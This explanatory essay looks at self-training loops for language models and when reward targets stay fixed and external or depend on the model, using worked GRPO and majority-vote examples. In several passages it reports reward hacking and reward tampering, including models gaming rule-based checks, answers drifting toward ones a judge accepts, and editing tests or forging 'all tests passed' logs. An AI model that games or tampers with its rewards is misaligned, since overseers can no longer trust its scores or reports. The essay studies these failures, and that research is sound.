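# Fixed external targets and model-dependent targets in self-training loops

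## Training loops, rewards and checkers

A self-training loop improves an AI model using the model's own outputs. The model answers a question many times, something scores the answers, and a small change to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats, often for thousands of rounds. The most common version for language models is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as central to the recent progress of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 models in mathematics, coding and science.

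The score in a self-training loop can come from a rule outside the model, such as the rules of chess or a set of tests that a program must pass. It can also come from a judgement that changes as the model changes, such as the model's own confidence or the approval of its users. Several researchers argue that an outside rule keeps the loop on course however long it runs, whereas a score that changes with the model lets the loop drift. The argument is plausible, but it relies on more assumptions than it first appears to.

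### One round on one problem

Suppose the question is how many positive divisors 60 has (the answer is 12). The model in training is the *policy*. For each prompt $x$, it defines a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over possible outputs $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Say we sample sixteen worked solutions from that distribution, each ending in a number. Four end in 12, nine end in 10 because they leave out 1 and 60, and the last three end in three other wrong numbers.

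Sixteen outputs per question is realistic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on how it trained its reasoning models, describes training a first model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 outputs per question, for a total of 512 outputs.

Each of the sixteen solutions gets a number, called the *reward*. The rule that assigns it is the *target*. If someone has stored the right answer, the target can be very simple. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it as 1 if the output is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise, so the four solutions that end in 12 get 1 and the other twelve get 0.

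A reward of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy question nearly every sample earns it. What matters for the update is how an output did compared with the others. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a cheap way to make that comparison, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the group of samples itself as the yardstick. The *group-relative advantage* of output $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

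$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that with 0/1 rewards, if a fraction $p$ of the samples succeed, each success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Training therefore strongly reinforces successes when they are rare and strongly discourages failures when they are rare. With twelve right and four wrong, for example, each correct solution would get about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all sixteen get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no signal in that round. *RePO* (2025), which proposes reusing old samples in GRPO, points out this weakness for questions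 that are far too easy or far too hard.

Then comes the gradient step. For each output, the training program computes which direction of change in the weights would make that output more probable, multiplies the direction by the advantage, and averages. In the notation of Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

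The step makes solutions like the four that ended in 12 a little more likely and solutions like the other twelve a little less likely. The target enters this formula only through $A$, so the update includes no explanation of what was wrong with "10", and the calculation is the same whether the rewards came from a theorem prover or coin flips.

The objective usually also includes a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is often the model as it was before training. The penalty equals a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that the reference policy would rarely produce. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference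 with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty in that run therefore slowed the model's movement without tying it to its starting point, and the reference policy changed during training even though the target stayed fixed.

On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run.

### Where the score can come from

The procedure above works with any process that turns an output into a number, so it doesn't need a stored answer. People have tried many such processes.

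| Source of the score | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Game engine | A sequence of moves | Whether each move is legal; at the end, a win, loss or draw |
| Test suite | A program | Pass or fail on each test, often reduced to one 0 or 1 |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a formal proof of it | Accept or reject |
| Reference answer | The output's final answer and the stored one | 1 for a match, otherwise 0 |
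| Learned reward model | A prompt and a response | A single number that predicts a preference |
| Majority vote | All the sampled answers to one prompt | 1 for answers that match the most frequent one, otherwise 0 |
| User's thumbs-up | A response, as one particular user reads it | Approval, disapproval, or no click at all |

The game engine, the test suite, the proof checker and the comparison with a stored answer are all *checkers*, programs that score by rule. They are attractive because checking an answer often takes far less work than finding one. One example, from He and colleagues, is Lean, a language for writing mathematics so formally that a program can confirm every step. A hard theorem may take a mathematician years to prove, but Lean checks the finished proof in seconds. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof took advantage of this difference. According to Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome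 to the Era of Experience*, it started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

Comparing against a reference answer is a more limited kind of check. Somebody has to solve the problem first, and the program has to be able to find the model's final answer, which is why DeepSeek required the model to put it in a set place, such as a box. The program also compares only the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward of 1 as a solution with none.

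Developers use learned reward models for tasks where nobody can write down a scoring rule, such as being helpful. DeepSeek built one from its language model's architecture, added a part that outputs a single number, and trained it on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another of the company's models, DeepSeek-V3, provided the preferences by judging each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score. The reward model's output is a guess about which response a judge would prefer, and it will sometimes be wrong.

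Errors in the reward matter because the gradient step pushes the model toward whatever scores well. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing better at the task it stands for. DeepSeek saw this with neural reward models in large-scale training, so it didn't use them for reasoning tasks. It had no alternative for general helpfulness, but used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer exposure risked the same problem. Checkers are less prone to reward hacking, though Mroueh cites earlier work by Lambert and colleagues in which models also hacked simple rule-based checks on constraints when the KL penalty was weak.

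The majority vote does away with outside information entirely. Shafayat and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt, took the most frequent one as if it were correct, and rewarded agreement with it. This is less silly than it sounds: answers on which a model's samples agree do tend to be right more often. But consider the sixteen solutions to the divisor question. Nine of them end in 10, so 10 wins. The nine wrong solutions now get a reward of 1 and an advantage of about +0.88, and the four correct ones get 0 and an advantage of about −1.13. The same update that was teaching the model to count divisors a moment ago is now teaching it to forget two of them. (In the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues the method kept pace with rewards from known answers early on, and accuracy later collapsed on the hardest dataset.)

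A thumbs-up also depends on the user who gives it. Users differ in what they know, and the model's earlier answers may have changed what they expect from it.

### The claim and its history

He and colleagues make one of the strongest cases for checkers. They write that compilers, proof assistants, game engines and scientific simulators are "entirely independent of the model's internal state," and infer that reward quality does not degrade with scale: "A compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves." Rewards that a model derives from its own probabilities lack this independence, and He and colleagues argue that these can only amplify the model's existing beliefs.

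Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A checker gives the same output the same score in round 10,000 as in round 1.
2. So the outputs that earn reward stay the same throughout training, and each update pushes toward them.
3. The checker's accuracy does not depend on the policy, so it survives the policy's getting better and producing harder things to check.
4. A score computed from the model's own judgement has neither property. An error in the model becomes an error in the score, and the next update writes the error back into the model.

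If all this holds, a loop with a checker can continue as long as there are problems left to solve, while a loop with a model-dependent score will eventually train the model on its own mistakes. He et al. are more cautious about the first claim than the second. They ran many experiments on rewards from the model's own signals, but they claim only preliminary evidence that external rewards escape the same ceiling.

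The idea is much older than language models that reason. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Richard Sutton (2001), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed a "Verification Principle" that an AI system can build up and keep knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. He was criticizing large hand-built knowledge bases. People could type in "birds have wings", but the system could not check whether it was true, so a person had to catch every error, and the system could never grow beyond what people could monitor. In a note written the day before, Sutton (2001) warned that verification is hard to provide. Anyone can state that a book is lying on a table, but spelling out the observations that would confirm it, even partly, is very complicated.

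By "itself", Sutton meant without a human overseer; he was not endorsing models that grade their own work. His favourite examples are game programs, where search and the rules of the game do the verifying. His distinction between two of these programs is finer than the one in the modern claim. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue verified its moves by search but relied on a position-scoring function that people had tuned and that it never assessed. Sutton thought the backgammon program TD-Gammon was better in this respect because it assessed and improved its own scoring function. He therefore counted it as a strength that part of the scoring changed as the program learned, though the rules still determined who had won at the end of the game.

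Silver and Sutton's version is broader still. They contrast "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action, with human prejudgement, where an expert rates the action before anyone has seen its consequences. They argue that prejudgement limits a system because it cannot discover strategies the rater fails to appreciate, and that a system without grounding becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge." Grounded rewards need not be fixed, however. Their examples include resting heart rate, exam results and a user's report on whether a cake tasted good. They also suggest using a neural network as the reward function and adjusting it during learning, based on users' satisfaction, to correct its errors. In their view, a target that changes in response to people can be a safeguard, which is in tension with premise 1.

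Others with similar views focus mostly on how fast a model learns. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checking, checking many solutions at once, low noise, and a graded score. He does not require the target to stay fixed or be beyond the model's influence. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, comes closer to the claim about drift. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, from December 2025, he calls the reward functions of RLVR "objective (non-gameable)" and says this is why laboratories could optimize against them for much longer than against human preferences. "Non-gameable" is too strong, given the finding that Mroueh cites. *DeepSeek-R1* makes the more defensible claim that a reward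 assigned by a model is easier to exploit than one assigned by predefined rules.

The papers do not all describe the same property, so "fixed" needs a definition. The label "verifiable" does not provide one, because Mroueh's category of correctness checks includes a language model acting as judge where no reference answer exists. A reward model whose weights are frozen during training gives the same output the same score throughout, but a policy can still learn to exploit it. A majority vote uses a rule that never changes, yet the score it gives to the answer "12" depends on what the other fifteen samples contain.

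Premise 3 is very plausible for Lean but less so for a test suite. A test suite covers only the cases its writer thought of, and a stronger policy may be better at finding the ones the writer missed. Premise 4 is that errors feed back, but it leaves open how quickly they do so and whether a small dependence on the model is enough to ruin a long run.

Even if every premise is true, the target can still be wrong. If the stored answer to the divisor question were 10, the target would be fixed and the model could not change it, but every round of training would make the model worse at counting divisors.

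## What makes a target fixed and external

A stored answer of 10 to the divisor question stays wrong forever. The majority vote in the example also picks 10, but a later version of the model might pick 12. One can tell the two cases apart by scoring one prompt and output at step 0, saving the text, and scoring exactly the same text again at step 1,000.

### Scoring the same output twice

Let $r_t(x,y)$ be the reward that the target gives output $y$ on prompt $x$ at training step $t$. The target is *fixed* if, for every prompt and output, this reward is the same at every step. It is *model-dependent* if the reward changes between steps because the model changed.

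A worked solution that ends in 12 gets a reward of 1 at both step 0 and step 1,000 if it is compared with a stored answer of 12. If it is compared with the majority vote instead, it gets 0 at step 0, when nine of the sixteen samples end in 10. The same solution gets 1 at step 1,000 if the model usually answers 12 by then.

The definition of a fixed target is only useful if the prompt and the output are the only inputs to the score. If all sixteen samples also counted as input, the majority rule would be fixed, because the rule never changed. Every other target would be fixed too once the model's weights were allowed as input, because any score is an unchanging function of the prompt, the output and the weights taken together.

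Votes are also noisy, so two votes by the same model can disagree. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) controls for this in an experiment close to the score-it-twice test. It compares a base model's majority answers with those of the same model after 20 steps of majority-vote training, using 64 samples per problem on 134 hard mathematics problems outside the training set. To measure the noise, it splits the later model's samples into two halves of 32 and counts how often the halves have different majority answers. If the base and later models' answers differ more often than that, the excess is evidence that the model moved the target. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the problems, and training corrected some of these, so in those cases the target moved toward the truth.

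A target can pass the test once and still depend on the model. A theorem about majority voting by He and colleagues assumes that the winning answer never changes during training. Where that assumption holds, the vote gives every output the same score at step 0 and step 1,000, just as a stored answer would. The score still depends on the model, but the model never changes in a way that would reveal this. A stricter version of the test is to check what the score would be if a different model did the voting.

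### Direct dependence and dependence through the world

A target depends on the model *directly* when the scorer uses the model's current weights. One example is self-certainty, a reward for confident predictions. He and colleagues give the formula as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $t$ now counts the tokens (roughly, words) of the output and $U$ is the distribution that makes every possible next token equally likely. The reward is high when the model's predictions are far from uniform. Imagine a vocabulary of two tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at every step, the output scores about 0.02. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the same output scores about 0.51, although not a letter of it has changed.

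Developers can keep a target from depending directly on the model being trained by freezing the scorer. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with language models for chemistry. One copy of the model describes a molecule in words, and a frozen second copy scores the description by how probable it makes the original molecule. After each phase, the researchers load the improved weights into both copies and swap the tasks, so the target is fixed within a phase but model-dependent across phases. They worried that a shifting reward would make it harder to tell which outputs deserve credit, and left training both copies at once to future work.

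Votes can be frozen in the same way. Shafayat and colleagues had a base model vote on the questions before training, stored the winning answers, and used them as targets. Training was much steadier than with votes that followed the changing model, and performance was comparable. Freezing doesn't correct errors in the stored answers, so if the base model's vote on the divisor question is 10, the target remains 10 throughout training.

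Dependence *through the world* is harder to remove. A model's predictions can change the outcomes it is scored on, even when the scoring doesn't use its weights. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted after discharge. A high-risk prediction can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The prediction then looks wrong in the records, although it would have been right if nobody had acted on it.

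People, like those records, can retain a model's earlier influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI system's actions can change that state, and the person may then reward the same response differently. Restoring the model's old weights would immediately undo direct dependence, but it would not restore the user's old expectations.

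The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Fybish and Susnjak call such changes exogenous and give the example of an ageing population. A target that changes only for exogenous reasons is neither fixed nor model-dependent. The score-it-twice test alone doesn't show whether the model or something else changed the world. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment to distinguish the two, which replaces the model's predictions with a pattern that flips at regular intervals and checks whether the incoming data change with the flips. An effect of the predictions would follow the flips, unlike the ageing of a population. The method worked on simulated data and on datasets with artificially added feedback, though it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs in some settings.

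An *external* target has neither kind of dependence: nothing that computes it uses the model or responds to the model's influence. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a formal version for an agent that learns its reward function as it acts. They call the learning *uninfluenceable* if, in slightly simplified notation,

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h),$$

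where $R$ is a reward function, $h$ is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and $\mu$ runs over the environments the agent might be in. The environment alone determines which reward function is right. The agent's actions can only help it find out which environment it is in.

Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, but if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses the answer by choosing which parent to ask. By this definition, an estimate of the reward can change every week and still be external, as long as only new facts change it. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting a reward network according to users' satisfaction, which would meet this condition only if the system could not change what satisfies users.

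Armstrong and colleagues also use a chess example to show why averages can mislead. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays White or Black, and the agent is normally rewarded for winning. Before the flip, it can arrange to be rewarded for losing instead. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the expected reward function is the same either way. But the agent will choose the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A target's average can stay constant while the model reverses individual scores, so the test compares scores output by output.

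### Fixed, external and correct

A fixed, external target is not necessarily correct. A target is *correct* if its scores match what its designers care about. A proof checker that works on a faithfully translated theorem is fixed, external and correct, but the stored answer of 10 is wrong even though it is fixed and external.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a mathematical example of a target that is fixed and external but wrong. Suppose we want programs that succeed on as many inputs as possible, but we can run each one only for a limited time. The initial program succeeds on $2k$ inputs, but always after the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each accepted update swaps two slow successes for one quick success, which raises the measured score by 1 and lowers the true score by 1. After $k$ updates under the same time limit, the measured score has risen from 0 to $k$, while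 the true score has fallen from $2k$ to $k$.

A target can also be external without being fixed. The reference answer to "How many moons does Saturn have?" changes when astronomers find more, and the revised answer is correct each time. A test that fails at random, perhaps because of a slow network, is external but neither fixed nor correct.

A target can also stay fixed throughout a run without being external. Suppose a model has permission to edit the tests for a coding task but never does. The tests stay the same only because of how the model happens to behave. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the process that produces the reward from gaming a reward function as it stands. Editing the tests would be tampering, while writing a program that passes weak tests without solving the task would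 be gaming. They also count interference with the scorer's information as tampering. This would include a program that writes "all tests passed" into the log that a grader reads, even if it leaves the grader's code unchanged.

Some model-dependent targets are more accurate than the fixed alternative. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes RLER, a robotics method that refits its reward model to the policy's own attempts between training rounds. On two real robot-arm tasks, success rates rose from 64% to 84% and from 60% to 86%, which was 8 to 12 percentage points better than with the original reward model kept fixed. *J-Zero* (2026) also trains its judge alongside the policy, on the grounds that a fixed judge would limit how far the policy could improve. To avoid reinforcing the judge's biases, it requires that the labels for training the judge not come from the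 judge's own scores. The majority vote on the divisor question, which is neither fixed nor external, has no such safeguard and gives the wrong answer.

### What moves under a fixed target

Even with a fixed target, other parts of the loop change, most obviously the sampled outputs, and this can change how often the target is right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used the same frozen judge to score a small model's wrong answers before and after training. The judge accepted 65% of them before and 89% after, because the model had moved to wrong answers that the judge was more likely to accept. Premise 3 of the argument for checkers, that a checker's accuracy doesn't depend on the policy, therefore doesn't follow from the target being fixed. It requires the checker to be right about every output the policy might produce.

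Fybish and Susnjak use standard terms for this distinction. A *covariate shift* changes which cases arrive but not the relation between cases and outcomes, as when a triage system changes which patients come to a hospital but not what their symptoms mean. A *concept shift* changes that relation. Training against a fixed target always produces something like a covariate shift, and a model-dependent target adds a concept shift.

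The baseline also changes. In GRPO, a correct solution always gets a reward of 1, but its advantage shrinks as more of the other samples succeed. The score-it-twice test therefore has to use the reward rather than the advantage.

Some training methods replace the group average with a *value function*, a learned estimate of the reward the policy will earn from a given point. This estimate should change as the policy changes. For the divisor question, before any of the answer is written, the correct estimate is 0.25 when a quarter of the samples succeed and 0.75 when three quarters do. The scoring function that TD-Gammon improved as it learned was a value estimate of this kind, so Sutton's praise for it is compatible with a fixed target.

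### Sorting the cases

The table applies the definitions to scoring methods that people use or propose. A target counts as external here if it is separate from the model from the moment training starts, so a frozen copy of the model qualifies, even though its mistakes will resemble the model's own.

| Source of the score | Fixed? | External? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Yes | Yes | The same statement and proof always get the same verdict. The formal statement may still misrepresent the problem. |
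| Hidden tests | Yes | Yes, if the model cannot alter the tests or the grader's inputs | The tests do not change, though they may miss errors. |
| Tests written by the model | Only if locked before training | Only if locked before training | A computer runs the tests, but the model decides what they check. |
| Reference answer | Yes | Yes | Someone stored it in advance, perhaps incorrectly. |
| Frozen reward model | Yes | Yes | Its weights do not change, but it can misjudge unfamiliar outputs. |
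| Majority vote | No | No | The votes come from the current policy. |
| Self-certainty | No | No | The current policy's probabilities are in the formula. |
| The model verifying its own answers | Only with a frozen copy | Only with a frozen copy | With current weights, each update can change the verdicts. |
| Live users | No | No | They are outside the model, but its outputs can change how they judge. |

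Opponents in games need separate treatment, because an opponent that learns changes the difficulty of winning without changing the rules for who has won.

The entry for self-verification departs from He and colleagues, who class it as external because checking can be much easier than solving. They used the Countdown puzzle, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target value, and prompted the model to check whether its expression worked. The correct answer to the arithmetic doesn't depend on the model, but the check does, because a language model performs it. Their 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned successfully with one wording of the verification prompt and failed with another, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. A calculator's verdict on an expression wouldn't depend on the model or the prompt's wording. Their category combines how easy a task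 is to check with whether the check depends on the model, which are separate questions.

A "self-judging" loop can have either a fixed or a model-dependent target. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy and its reward evolve together as a coupled system. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts self-rewarding but uses a frozen copy of the base model as the judge, so the target is fixed.

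### Three meanings of "stable"

People who call a training loop stable may mean that the weights converge, that the target stays fixed, or that the result does not depend on the model's starting errors. A loop can have any one of these properties without the other two.

Weights settle when the loop reaches a fixed point, a state that another round of training leaves unchanged. Gower-Winter and colleagues use a related idea, *performative stability*, for models that affect their own data. A performatively stable model $\theta_{PS}$ satisfies

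$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where $D(\theta_{PS})$ is the data that result from using the model and $\ell$ is its error. It is the best model for the data it causes, so retraining has no reason to change it. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank therefore charges a high interest rate, and the rate causes the default. The data confirm the prediction and retraining leaves it in place. A different model might have caused better data and made fewer errors overall.

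Language models can also settle on wrong answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own majority votes on AIME 2025 problems. The share of samples that gave the most common answer approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. Once all the samples agree, every advantage is zero and the vote no longer changes the model, so the loop is stable even though the model's answers are wrong.

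If the target stays fixed, scores from different steps are comparable. R1-Zero's AIME 2024 scores from before and after training can be compared because both were graded against the same answers. A rise in majority-vote reward is harder to interpret, since it could reflect better answers or just more agreement. PEBBLE, a robotics method that *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also covers, learns its reward model from preferences and rescores all stored experience whenever that model changes. Training therefore never mixes scores from different versions of the reward model, but scores logged under an earlier version still aren't comparable with current ones.

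Independence from starting errors is the most demanding of the three. The theorem by He and colleagues implies that majority voting lacks it. If the winning answer never changes and each update makes it more probable, the policy converges to giving that answer every time. A model whose most common answer is initially 12 ends up always answering 12, whether or not 12 is correct. The assumption that the winner never changes is strong, and the repaired majorities in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* suggest that it can fail when training on some problems changes the answers to others.

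A stored answer of 12 pushes both models toward 12, provided each of them sometimes produces it. A question that every sample gets wrong contributes no training signal.

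## Why a fixed reward keeps the goal of training still

A stored answer never changes which outputs it rewards, however much the model itself has changed. To compare this with a changing target, let $\varphi$ stand for everything a score depends on besides the prompt and the output, such as a stored answer, a judge's weights or the latest count of votes. Training raises the expected score of the policy's outputs:

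$$F(\theta,\varphi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\varphi(x,y)\big].$$

With a fixed reward, $\varphi$ is constant, so $F$ depends only on the weights. Every successful step then increases the same function. The average of a 0/1 reward cannot exceed 1, so a score that only rises must eventually level off. The loop also can't cycle, because returning to an earlier policy would mean returning to its lower score.

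With a self-judged reward, $\varphi$ follows $\theta$. A small update changes the score by roughly

$$\Delta F \approx \nabla_\theta F\cdot\Delta\theta+\nabla_\varphi F\cdot\Delta\varphi.$$

The term in $\Delta\theta$ is the improvement under the old target, and a good gradient step makes it positive. The term in $\Delta\varphi$ is the effect of the change in the target. The training program leaves this term out because it treats the rewards as constants. If the term is negative and large enough, a step that raises the score under the old target lowers it under the new one.

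### Two answers under two rewards

Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability 0.4. Each round multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by $e\approx 2.72$. This factor comes from a formula that He and colleagues use. The policy that maximizes the expected reward, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy, multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the total is 1. With $\beta=1$ and a 0/1 reward, the odds of the rewarded answer grow by a factor of $e$. (One real gradient step goes only part of the way, so real training would need more rounds.)

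Under the gold reward, the odds of the correct answer rise from 0.67 to 1.81, a probability of 0.64. Under a majority vote with a large sample, the wrong answer wins with about 60% of the votes, and the odds of the correct answer fall from 0.67 to 0.25, a probability of 0.20.

| Round | Correct answer, gold reward | Correct answer, majority vote | Average reward under the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
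| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Both loops converge at the same rate. The vote has a higher average training reward in every round, so someone who watched only that reward would prefer the vote.

If $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, the gold score is just $p$, which has one peak, at $p=1$. The average reward under the vote is $\max(p,\,1-p)$. This has peaks at both ends and a valley at 0.5, so a model that starts at 0.4 climbs to the wrong peak. If it had started at 0.6, the vote and the gold reward would have trained it identically. (The sharpening theorem of He and colleagues, which the previous section described, is the general version of this.)

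The same answer wins every vote in this example, so the target stays fixed. Training on a stored wrong answer would give the same numbers. The damage comes from the target being wrong, and the model's influence on the target matters only because it determined which answer won.

The target does drift if a designer who wants more variety rewards whichever answer is currently rarer. In round 1 that is the correct answer, which rises from 0.40 to 0.64. The wrong answer is now rarer, so round 2 rewards it and the correct answer falls back to 0.40, after which the cycle repeats forever. Each update raises the expected score under that round's target, from 0.40 to 0.64 in round 1 and from 0.36 to 0.60 in round 2. But the gain disappears once the target is updated for the new policy. The score is then 0.36 after round 1 and 0.40, its starting value, after round 2. No fixed reward could produce this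 cycle if every step raised the expected score.

### The success rate under GRPO

GRPO complicates the picture, because the same reward earns a different advantage as the model's success rate changes. One might worry that this makes the goal depend on the model after all. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that it need not. In the idealized case of exact averages and no KL penalty, the expected update on a question with success probability $p$ is

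$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, a function that increases with the success probability $p$ and is the same in every round. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, maximizes $p$ itself in its simplest form, and fine-tuning only on correct samples maximizes something close to $\log p$.

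On a single question, all three objectives peak at $p=1$. With several questions, the stretch affects which improvements count most. Raising the success rate on a hard question from 5% to 10% counts the same under REINFORCE as raising it on an easier question from 50% to 55%, but about twice as much under GRPO and about seven times as much under $\log p$. All these objectives are averages over questions, so even perfect ascent can lower the success rate on some questions.

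Mroueh adds the KL penalty and derives the success rate round by round. Let $p_{n-1}$ be the success rate of the previous policy and let $s=\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. GRPO gives each correct output an advantage of $(1-p_{n-1})/s$ and each wrong one $-p_{n-1}/s$. The next policy maximizes the expected advantage minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the *reference* policy. As in the two-answer example, its probability for each output is proportional to the reference probability times $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the output's advantage.

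All correct outputs share one multiplier and all wrong outputs share another. The new odds of success are therefore the reference odds times the ratio of the two multipliers. Dividing exponentials subtracts their exponents, and $(1-p_{n-1})+p_{n-1}=1$, so

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta s}\right).$$

Solving for $p_n$ gives the recursion:

$$p_n=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)}.$$

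With a reference success rate of 0.2, a KL weight $\beta$ of 1 and negligible smoothing, the reference odds are 0.25 and $s$ starts at 0.4. The new odds are therefore $0.25\times e^{2.5}\approx 3.05$, which raises the success rate to 0.75. The rate then falls to 0.72 and 0.70 and settles near 0.68.

The success rate stops short of 1 because the penalty pulls the policy toward a reference that succeeds only a fifth of the time. The two-answer example had no fixed reference, since it measured the divergence from the latest policy. More surprisingly, the success rate falls from 0.75 to 0.68 even though the reward is correct and never changes. This happens because each round scales its advantages using the previous policy's success rate. In the second round $s$ is 0.43 rather than 0.40, so the advantages are slightly smaller relative to the penalty, and the best policy is slightly closer to the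 reference.

So a fixed reward doesn't by itself give each round the same objective. But the overshoot comes from solving each round completely before updating the scale. Combining the function from Davis and Recht with the penalty gives the fixed function $2\arcsin\sqrt p-\beta\,\text{KL}$. Setting its slope to zero gives the same equation for $p$ as the fixed points of Mroueh's recursion. On a question with only two possible outputs, small enough steps up this function would raise $p$ from 0.20 to 0.68 and stop there.

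Large rounds can not only overshoot but also keep the success rate from settling, even under a gold reward. Mroueh reports that the recursion diverges with $\beta=5$ and a reference success rate of 0.001. Iterating it with his smoothing constant of 0.00001 takes the success rate from 0.001 to about 0.35, then back to about 0.0015, after which it keeps swinging between low and high values.

The recursion assumes a 0/1 reward, a fixed reference policy from which training starts, and a reference success rate strictly between 0 and 1. It leaves out clipping, which limits how far a round can push an output's probability. It also assumes that every round finds the exact best policy among all possible probability distributions, so training on one question never affects another. Mroueh partly relaxes this last assumption by showing that if the errors from imperfect optimization, measured as distances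 between policies, add up to at most $\delta^*$ over the whole run, the final success rate is within $2\delta^*$ of the predicted one.

Under these assumptions, every fixed point lies above the reference success rate, because the exponential in the denominator is always less than 1, which makes $p_n$ greater than $p_{\text{ref}}$ regardless of the previous round. There can be several fixed points. In the example with $p_{\text{ref}}=0.2$, there is another very close to 1, and a run that got above about 0.94 would climb to it instead of returning to 0.68. Convergence to a particular fixed point also requires a large enough $\beta$. For the fixed point at 0.68, the threshold is about 0.39, so $\beta = 1$ is sufficient.

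Mroueh tested the theory by training a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. On 1,319 test questions, with 50 samples for each, the average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. Some questions quickly reached 100%, others oscillated, and those with a reference success rate of zero barely moved. The distance from the predicted fixed points shrank during training and then stopped shrinking. These results are decent support for the general pattern, but the test questions were not used in training, and the recursion doesn't model how learning transfers between questions.

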